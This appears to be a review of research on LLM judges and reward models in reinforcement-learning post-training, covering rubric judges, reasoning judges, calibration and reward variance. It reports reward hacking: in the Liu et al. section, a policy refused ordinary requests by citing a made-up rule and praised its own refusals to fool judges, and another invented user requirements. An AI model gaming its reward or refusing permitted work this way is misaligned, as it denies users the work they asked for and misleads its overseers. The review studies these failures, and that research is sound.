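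Under the weak judge, the proxy reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain. Under the strong judge, neither the panel's reward nor the HealthBench score fell appreciably. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the same rise of about 25 percentage points in rejected credits, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

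These results are better evidence that a stronger judge delays the separation of reward and performance than that it prevents it. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weaker one, but the types of error and their proportions were nearly the same. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied a required statement, or when it covered the right topic without making the required claim. A policy trained against the strong judge can still exploit these errors, although it did not do so at an increasing rate in these runs.

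Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the weak judge's failure without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking or began to grow partway through training. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

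A stronger judge cannot make up for a poor rubric, though. After the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to criteria that required true statements or penalised unwanted content. A policy could therefore score well by adding material, even false material. The strong judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but did not eliminate it. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact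 sizes of these differences are uncertain.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons through an answer before scoring it might notice faults that a judge scoring immediately would miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, and they used its scores to train smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

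The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges learned in two stages. In the first, they imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded them for matching the gold score. The reward was 1 − (error)²/81, so a score that was off by three points still received 0.89. The second stage helped mainly by reducing malformed verdicts from 5–10% of outputs to less than 1%.

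Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, the results matched the first view. Most policies reached the maximum proxy reward of 9, and all ended with a low gold reward. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold reward and raised its peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. Neither did KL penalties of four strengths or giving that judge rubrics written by the gold judge.

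With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores went up and stayed up. The gold reward rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Training with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had this result even though, on a fixed test set, that judge agreed slightly less with the gold judge's scores than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

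Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had largely stopped answering, although on a plot its results look like excellent evidence for the second view. The policy refused ordinary requests, cited a made-up rule that forbade them, and added text that praised the refusal. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it claimed that it was not allowed to write essays. It used the same strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, even though its instructions told it to look for attempts at manipulation. Several revisions of the instructions to target this exact behaviour also failed.

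The strategy worked on another judge too. Arena-Hard-V2 is a newer version of ArenaHard that can use GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy scored 89.6% on its creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower on the technical requests, at 39.1%, and policies trained from the other two starting models did worse on the benchmark.

A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on technical requests, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had learned to invent requirements, attribute them to the user, and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and favour the policy's answer over the competing answer.

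The steep rise in gold reward therefore reflects success at persuading judges. The slow rise before it may include some real improvement, but it is impossible to tell how much from the gold reward alone.

Further experiments suggest why the gold judge failed along with the training judge. Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained on those judges got high proxy rewards but low gold rewards. Gold rewards also rose with the length of the reasoning that judges had learned from, which averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens.

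Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential to the high gold rewards. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained on this reasoning learns the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its standards, so outputs that exploit the trained judge also exploit the gold judge. They did not test this directly, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because the training judges had never imitated GPT-4.1. Some weaknesses are probably common to many language models.

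### Calibrated judges

A judge can also be better in the sense that its confidence is accurate. It is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right, about 30% of those to which it gives 0.3 are right, and so on. Suppose two judges each grade 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| Probability the judge gives | Number of answers | Right, with judge A | Right, with judge B |
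|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 25 |

Both judges give an average score of 0.6, which equals the share of answers that are right. Judge A is calibrated, but judge B is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second. Judge B's expected calibration error, the average distance between stated probability and actual frequency, is 0.2. A judge can therefore be miscalibrated even when its average reward equals average accuracy. Calibration also isn't enough to make a judge useful, because a judge that gave all 100 answers a probability of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, but the policy could learn nothing from its scores.

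Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a calibrated judge during training. The judge is built on a language model of about 27 billion parameters. It reads a problem and a proposed solution, without the answer key, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the two options in both orders and average the results, which removes any preference for the option listed first. They then correct the average using two constants fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. This lowers a raw probability of 0.8 to about 0.71, and 0.5 to about 0.36.

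Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay on the same scale as the probabilities. Suppose four correct answers score 0.97, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.95. The usual formula gives the first an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, as if they differed greatly in quality. Without the division, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01, so the update is small.

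Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems, for a total of 25,600 answers over the run, which were checked against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to fool the judge. The judge's expected calibration error on these answers was 0.074.

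The policy's accuracy also rose from 72.2% to 76.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems scored without a judge. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

It is less clear that calibration was responsible. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy with a judge that used the same underlying language model, prompt and correction procedure but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions. This judge's calibration error was almost twice as large, at 0.141, yet the policy trained with it reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise. One reason for the small difference is that GRPO cancels out any error shared by all the answers to a problem.

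Another reason is that in 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so the judges could provide almost no usable signal. In groups with a single right answer, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge.

The judge's calibration also did not carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, although that difference too is within the noise. On code, answers with a raw probability above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, perhaps because the judge reads programs without running them.

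The main result comes from a single 100-step run on mathematics, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold reward did not begin its steep rise until at least step 700. The flat gap is good evidence that the judge was reliable for those 100 steps, but it does not rule out a later failure.

### If the gold judge has the same blind spots

The main objection to the second view is that most of the favourable curves compare one language model's scores with another's, which cannot reveal an error that both models share. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, a policy of 8 billion parameters learned to fool the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, by inventing rules. Other researchers chose that same model for its accuracy, and it was the strong training judge in the rubric experiments.

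A panel reduces this risk but may not remove it. In the rubric experiments, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical and scientific experts, using a score that averages performance on criteria the experts passed and criteria they failed. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two training judges were therefore only 4 to 6 points apart when measured against the experts, compared with 9 to 16 points when measured against the panel. This difference would be expected if strong models shared some habits of judgement that experts do not have, but it is only suggestive, because the two comparisons use different measures and different answers, and experts also disagree with one another.

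Comparing judges from different developers offers some reassurance about rankings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes five methods for training a policy to summarise Reddit posts. The gold reward model and a separate judge, Gemma-3-27B, ranked the five in the same order. But the gold model gave the best method a win rate of 60.0%, Gemma gave it 43.7%, and a third judge gave it 78.5%. Agreement on rankings can support a claim that one policy is better than another, but not how good either is. It also offers no protection when all the judges overrate the same answer.

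The best reply is to measure performance without a judge. The MATH500 results, measured this way, show that a policy trained with a strong judge can improve as much as one trained with the answer key, at least over a short run. The AIME results from Nvidia are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. But answer keys exist mainly for tasks that least need a judge. For essays and advice, someone has to read what the policy writes. Liu and colleagues did so and discovered that their policy had stopped answering.

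## Third view: the most accurate reward model is not always the best teacher

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers. Its accuracy is the same whether it scores the better answer of a pair 0.001 higher or 10 higher. The policy, however, learns from the size of these gaps. On the third view, a reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher, meaning that policies trained on its scores improve slowly or hardly at all.

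Most supporters of this view claim only that accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a reward model. A few results seem to support the stronger claim that a moderately accurate reward model can train a better policy than a very accurate one, but these results need more careful interpretation.

### Nearly equal scores make learning slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove the central result. It concerns reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the policy gives to a prompt x:

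Var(x) = E[(r(x, y) − mean score)²], with y drawn from the policy

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. It is large when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to give. An answer that the policy almost never gives barely affects the variance.

The theorem applies to policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. In its basic form, policy gradient adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the average score fastest. Let t be the training time needed to raise the average reward on some prompt by a chosen amount γ. Then

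t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

Here V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on γ, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for both the gold reward and the proxy, and the reward model's accuracy does not appear in it.

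Each answer moves the policy in proportion to its probability and to the distance between its score and the average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the reward variance. This stops the gradient from growing quickly, which rules out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration.

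The bound gives a minimum time, so low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can still be slow when variance is high. The proof also assumes exact gradients and an infinitely small learning rate.

Suppose, for example, that the policy gives each of three answers, A, B and C, a third of the time, so the average gold reward is 0.5. The "narrow" reward model ranks all three correctly, while the "wide" one reverses B and C.

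| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0.17 |
| Narrow model | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Wide model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 |

Suppose the policy stores one number for each answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Policy gradient changes each number by the product of the step size, the answer's probability, and the difference between its score and the average score. With a step size of 3, the number for an answer with probability 1/3 changes by its score minus the average.

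The narrow model changes the numbers by +0.01, 0 and −0.01, which raises the probability of A from 33.3% to 33.7% and the average gold reward from 0.500 to 0.503. The wide model changes them by +0.5, −0.5 and 0, which raises the probability of A to 50.6% and the average gold reward to 0.600. The narrow model needs about 30 updates to reach the same average gold reward.

The wide model does well here because it still ranks the best answer first. If it had ranked C first, the same variance would have quickly driven the policy towards the worst answer.

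Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for policies that store a separate number for each answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one gives one good answer a high score and all the others low scores, ranking those others almost entirely in the wrong order. They stress that accurate reward models can still be good teachers, because both fast and slow reward models exist at almost any level of accuracy. The result does not extend to best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

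### Faster learning in short runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the gold model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. Like GRPO, RLOO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, but it does not divide by the standard deviation.

They trained five proxies on different mixtures of on-policy answers, which are sampled from the policy itself, and answers that other models had written for a public dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but nearly removes the gaps between scores on those prompts. They then rescaled each model so that its scores across all prompts had the same overall spread.

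| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

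The gold model with reduced gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The reward variances in the table may explain this. The rescaling sets the total variance of each model's scores to 1, so a reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation in gold scores is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy learn which answer is better.

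The advantage did not last with longer training, as the gold reward under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. The experiment therefore supports a claim about speed in short runs, and that claim is compatible with the eventual decline that the first view predicts.

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. But there were only six models, and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In three variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold reward, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward. Reward variance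 therefore predicts how fast the proxy reward will rise better than it predicts how much the answers will improve.

### Whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the problem

GRPO's division seems to restore the missing gaps. If a group contains each of the three answers above once, the narrow model's advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the wide model's become +1.22, −1.22 and 0. With the same step size as before, one update now raises the average gold reward to 0.83 under the narrow model and 0.76 under the wide one, so the more accurate narrow model is again the better teacher.

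GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also cancel the constant factor of 0.001 that reduced the gold model's gaps in the experiment. GRPO would therefore produce the same updates with that reward model as with the gold model, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and the small constant in the denominator. The theorem does not cover GRPO directly, because after the division the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. It applies better to versions without the division, such as the one Agnihotri and Kapoor used.

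Razin and colleagues discuss the cruder remedy of multiplying all scores by a constant. They warn that when reward variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few sampled answers may be mostly noise, which multiplication would also amplify. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the scores did not change the trends. They also tried dividing each reward model's scores by its own typical spread within a prompt. The original measure of reward variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, but only 0.28 with the gain in gold reward. Both remedies use one factor for all prompts, whereas GRPO uses a different one for each group, so these results do not settle the question for GRPO.

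Noise is also a concern in GRPO, though in another form, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless score differences between equally good answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor avoided this problem by leaving out the division. When scores vary little, the policy learns little from the prompt without the division, but may learn from errors in the scores with it. A reward model would have to rank answers perfectly to be safe, and no trained reward model does.

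Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with four public reward models, but they sampled only two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives any unequal pair of scores equal and opposite advantages of a fixed size, so the size of the gap between the scores can have had little effect. For one 1-billion-parameter policy, the reward model with the lowest variance raised the gold reward most, by 0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the other three. That reward model had also been among the best under RLOO, so the result is not clear evidence about the effect of the division, but it gives little reason to choose a reward model by its variance when training with GRPO.

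### The best teacher depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, because the policy determines which answers are scored. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, Y and Z. One reward model gives Y a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for Z. If a policy gives Y 10% of the time and Z once in a million, its reward variance is 0.36 under the Y model and 0.000004 under the Z model. The policy will learn quickly with the Y model, but its score from the Z model will almost always be −1. For a policy with those two probabilities swapped, the Z model is the better teacher. Razin and colleagues use essentially this construction to prove their result about different policies.

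The effect also appeared in practice, in experiments using RLOO and the four public reward models. A version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on example answers improved most with RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which raised its gold reward by 0.320, compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the other three. But the instruction-tuned version of the same language model improved most with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (0.124) and least with RM-Tulu-V2-8B (0.097).

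A fixed benchmark cannot reveal this reversal because its answers do not come from the policy being trained. RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranks 86.0% of the dataset's pairs correctly regardless of which policy it trains.

High reward variance was not enough either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with all three policies in this comparison and raised the proxy reward most each time. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and it never produced the largest gain in gold reward.

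### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the result

Doubts about the value of accuracy predate this theory. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained policies to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points during its training, producing versions with accuracies from about 44% to 77%. In all three tasks, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate ones lead the policy to overfit.

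This is now mainly of historical interest. The policies were T5 models, the largest with about 770 million parameters, and all the reward models used one small architecture. The evaluation is also weak, because the reward models that scored the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate. A policy could have appeared best because they mistakenly scored its outputs too highly.

Reward variance does not fully explain the paradox either. For the smallest policy, the best teacher's scores varied more than those of the most accurate reward model on relevance and completeness, but less on factuality. These variances also come from different training runs, so they partly reflect how the policies changed.

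Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the link more systematically. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels randomly reversed. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

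Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for these figures, but among pairs with similar accuracy, some showed almost no decline in gold reward as optimisation increased and others showed a clear one. The regressional form of Goodhart's law alone would not produce such differences. Calibration predicted the measure much less well than accuracy did, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

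The correlations may be weaker in ordinary use. Randomly reversed labels make a reward model worse without giving it a consistent bias. Real preference data often favour long or confident answers, and a policy can more easily learn to exploit such a consistent bias.

Wen and colleagues also looked for better ways to test a reward model. Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the PPO result from 0.64 to 0.67, and the best alternative statistic reached 0.69. With the total number of answers fixed, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking more answers requires more comparisons from annotators. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons instead, extra answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results, though with diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage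 in predicting PPO results.

The most informative comparisons were between high-ranking and middling answers for PPO, and between middling and poor answers for best-of-n. A likely reason is that PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish between good answers for more of the run. Bai and colleagues had also found that they needed comparisons between very good answers, which they lacked.

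### When PPO results level off

*RewardBench 2* shows a sharper contrast between best-of-n and PPO. Its best-of-n test used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers from one fixed policy, on tasks in mathematics, code, instruction following and factual knowledge. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the resulting performance.

The PPO test used 17 reward models and the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse policies. But once a reward model scored 49.8 on the benchmark, higher scores, up to 68.5, made almost no difference. Those policies all scored about the same as a policy trained with DPO on the same preference data, which reached 60.3. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run over several training settings. Selecting the best checkpoint is sensible if the aim is to produce a good policy,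 but it hides how soon each run would have declined.

The plateau holds only when the reward model matches the policy's base model and training prompts. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different language model than the policy, even though both belonged to the Llama family. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on a different distribution of prompts than the one used in PPO. For this reason, some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark produced poor policies.

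*RewardBench 2* attributes the difference to an on-policy factor. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, but PPO changes it, so the reward model has to score new kinds of answers. A reward model built from the same starting model as the policy and trained on similar prompts may judge those answers more reliably. The experiments show that a mismatch between the reward model and the policy does harm, but they do not show why. The practical advice is to train a reward model from one's own starting model using the recipe of a top-scoring one, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

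This helps to explain why studies disagree about how well reward-model accuracy predicts policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported a high correlation between the two, but it measured performance after DPO training, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align*. In DPO, the reward model does not score the policy's outputs as the policy changes.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

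Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of two judges that score about the same on a benchmark. One was Qwen3-14B, a general language model, and the other was RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically as a judge. Both write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
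|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 pairs | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right verdicts with wrong reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Policy's average task score during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

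The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but Lai and colleagues found a difference in the judges' reasoning. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare that reasoning with reference explanations of why one answer was better, and counted how often a judge reached the correct verdict for a different reason. In one illustration, a user describes a humiliating presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because it uses bullet points.

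These reasons matter even though the policy is not given them. A verdict based on bullet points is right only while good answers happen to have more of them. Once the policy learns to put bullet points in poor answers, the reward model starts to reward those too. A benchmark made of other models' answers does not test for this failure.

Lai and colleagues then trained judges by rewarding them only when both the verdict and the explanation matched the reference. Rewarding correct verdicts alone had raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but had also raised its share of wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding both raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered that share to 29.2%. The policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks before training, 59.4 after training with the judge rewarded on verdicts alone, and 61.7 after training with the judge rewarded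 on both.

Across the judges in the study, the share of cases with both a correct verdict and a correct reason correlated with the policy's average score at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These figures come from only a handful of judges, including the ones Lai and colleagues had trained to give better reasons.

All of the best policy's improvement also came from three benchmarks of general requests, where language models do the grading. Its scores on mathematics, science, code and precise instruction following fell slightly. The reference explanations also came mostly from a language model. A judge that reasons like Gemini 3 Pro may therefore produce policies that other language models rate highly because they share its blind spots, a problem the second view also faces. The collapse under RRM-32B is harder to explain this way, because the average there included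 tasks with mechanical checks.

### Only some errors do harm

One reply to the third view is that accuracy predicts policy performance poorly because it counts every error equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply and sorts errors by their effect on how fast the gold reward rises. It shares several authors with the paper on reward variance.

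| Effect | What the reward model gets wrong | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | It gives a bad answer a higher score than the best one | The policy may move towards the bad answer |
| Harmful | It gives a bad but likely answer a middling score | The policy may get stuck there for a long time |
| Usually benign | It misjudges an answer but still scores it below the policy's average | The answer becomes less likely anyway |
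| Benign | It misjudges an answer the policy almost never gives | The answer has almost no influence |
| Beneficial | It gives a mediocre but likely answer a low score | The policy avoids getting stuck there |

Here is an example of the beneficial case. Suppose the best answer has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a gold reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and every other answer has a gold reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The stored number for each answer grows in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That product is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre answer's number grows about 26 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, which leaves reward variance close to zero, and learning stalls.

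Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. The average reward drops to −0.98, and only the best answer scores above it. The policy moves straight towards that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The proof covers one prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model. It also treats the answers as unrelated, but if the best and mediocre answers are similar, learning one may help with the other. An experiment with GRPO on a language model still gave some support for the proof's conclusion. The policy had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, and one reward gave half credit for each. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one, whereas a reward that gave credit only for meeting both led it to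 learn both. There were exceptions, in which half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

Shang and colleagues used the taxonomy to define a harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a worse answer scores at least as high as the better one, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count the error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. For example, if the policy's average is 2.0 and the reward model gives the better answer 0.5 and the worse one 1.0, training should usually push both down, so the mistake probably does little harm.

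They compared the measures by using 13 reward models to train four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. The taxonomy helps explain why some errors matter more than others, but it is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward model.

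*Personalized RewardBench* reports that its scores are more closely linked to the performance of trained policies than scores on the three earlier benchmarks are. A reward model's accuracy may therefore predict policy performance better when the benchmark tests the preferences that the policy will have to satisfy. But this result concerns individual users' preferences and may not hold for general-purpose training.

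### What a predictive test would measure

A test meant to predict the result of reinforcement learning should start with the intended training prompts and several of the policy's own answers to each. The evidence for using the policy's own answers is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that using them did not consistently improve prediction, but their reward models differed only in the number of random label errors in their training data. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models that were accurate on the dataset's answers but inaccurate on the policy's were poor teachers.

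The test should also process scores the way the training algorithm does. For RLOO, the raw score gaps between answers to the same prompt matter. For GRPO, the test should check how often the ordering is right after dividing by the group's standard deviation, especially in groups whose scores are almost equal. Errors that place a bad but common answer above the policy's average should count more than errors among answers that are already losing probability.

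None of these measurements would catch a judge like RRM-32B if its verdicts on the starting policy's answers are mostly right. Catching it requires testing on answers that the policy does not give yet but could easily learn to give. A tester could add headings, confident phrasing or extra length to the worse answer in each pair and count how many verdicts change. The tester would also have to repeat the measurements on later checkpoints, because the policy's answers change during training.

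Razin and colleagues made the closest existing attempt at a combined measure by averaging each reward model's reward variance and accuracy before training. The correlation between this average and the gain in gold reward was 0.94 in their main experiment, 0.89 and 0.73 in two variants, and 0.29 in another variant where the reward models all had similar variance. Until a measure predicts this gain reliably across such changes, a short trial run with each candidate reward model, scored by something other than that reward model, is a safer way to choose.

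## Fourth view: judging and answering are one ability that can be trained together

The first three views treat the reward model and the policy as separate models. The fourth view holds that judging an answer and writing one draw on largely the same ability, so training a model to do either should make it better at both. One model could then fill both roles, and its judging would improve along with its answers instead of falling behind them.

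There is reasonable evidence that training a model to judge answers also makes it better at answering, but much weaker evidence that the two abilities keep pace with each other over a long training run.

### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter model produce its own training signal. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of scoring an answer out of 5. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, then used DPO to train the next version of the model on these preference pairs.

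| | After fine-tuning on examples | After one self-rewarding round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Both abilities improved, although the self-rewarding rounds added no new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading, because grading is itself an instruction to follow. But the gain in judging is small. On a test of about 190 prompts, the share for which the model reproduced the full human ranking rose from 13.1% to 14.3%, a difference of about two prompts.

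The large gain in judging came earlier, when adding the 1,630 scoring examples to the first stage raised agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. The addition left answering unchanged. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained with the scoring examples won 30.5% of comparisons against the one trained without them and lost 30.9%.

The rise in win rate is also hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgements. The researchers' own blind comparison on 50 prompts also showed an improvement. But on tests with answer keys, the two self-rewarding rounds lowered scores slightly, from 60.3 to 57.7 on school mathematics and from 57.5 to 53.1 on a set of hard science questions.

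*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. An 8-billion-parameter model writes answers and scores them as before, but it also compares pairs of its own judgements and picks the more accurate one. DPO trains the model on both kinds of choices. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest of the answers with near-top scores. The judge was trained only in the first two of four rounds, and a second run with the same length control left out judge training entirely.

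| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With judge training: win rate | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| With judge training: agreement with people | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Without judge training: win rate | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Without judge training: agreement with people | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

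Answering improved in every round of both runs, but judging did not. In the main run, agreement with people peaked in round 2 and ended where it had started. In the run without judge training, it ended slightly lower, while the win rate rose by 10 points. According to the paper, this happened because the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. The test again has only 190 prompts, so changes of two or three points may be noise, but these figures give no evidence that judging and answering improved as a single ability.

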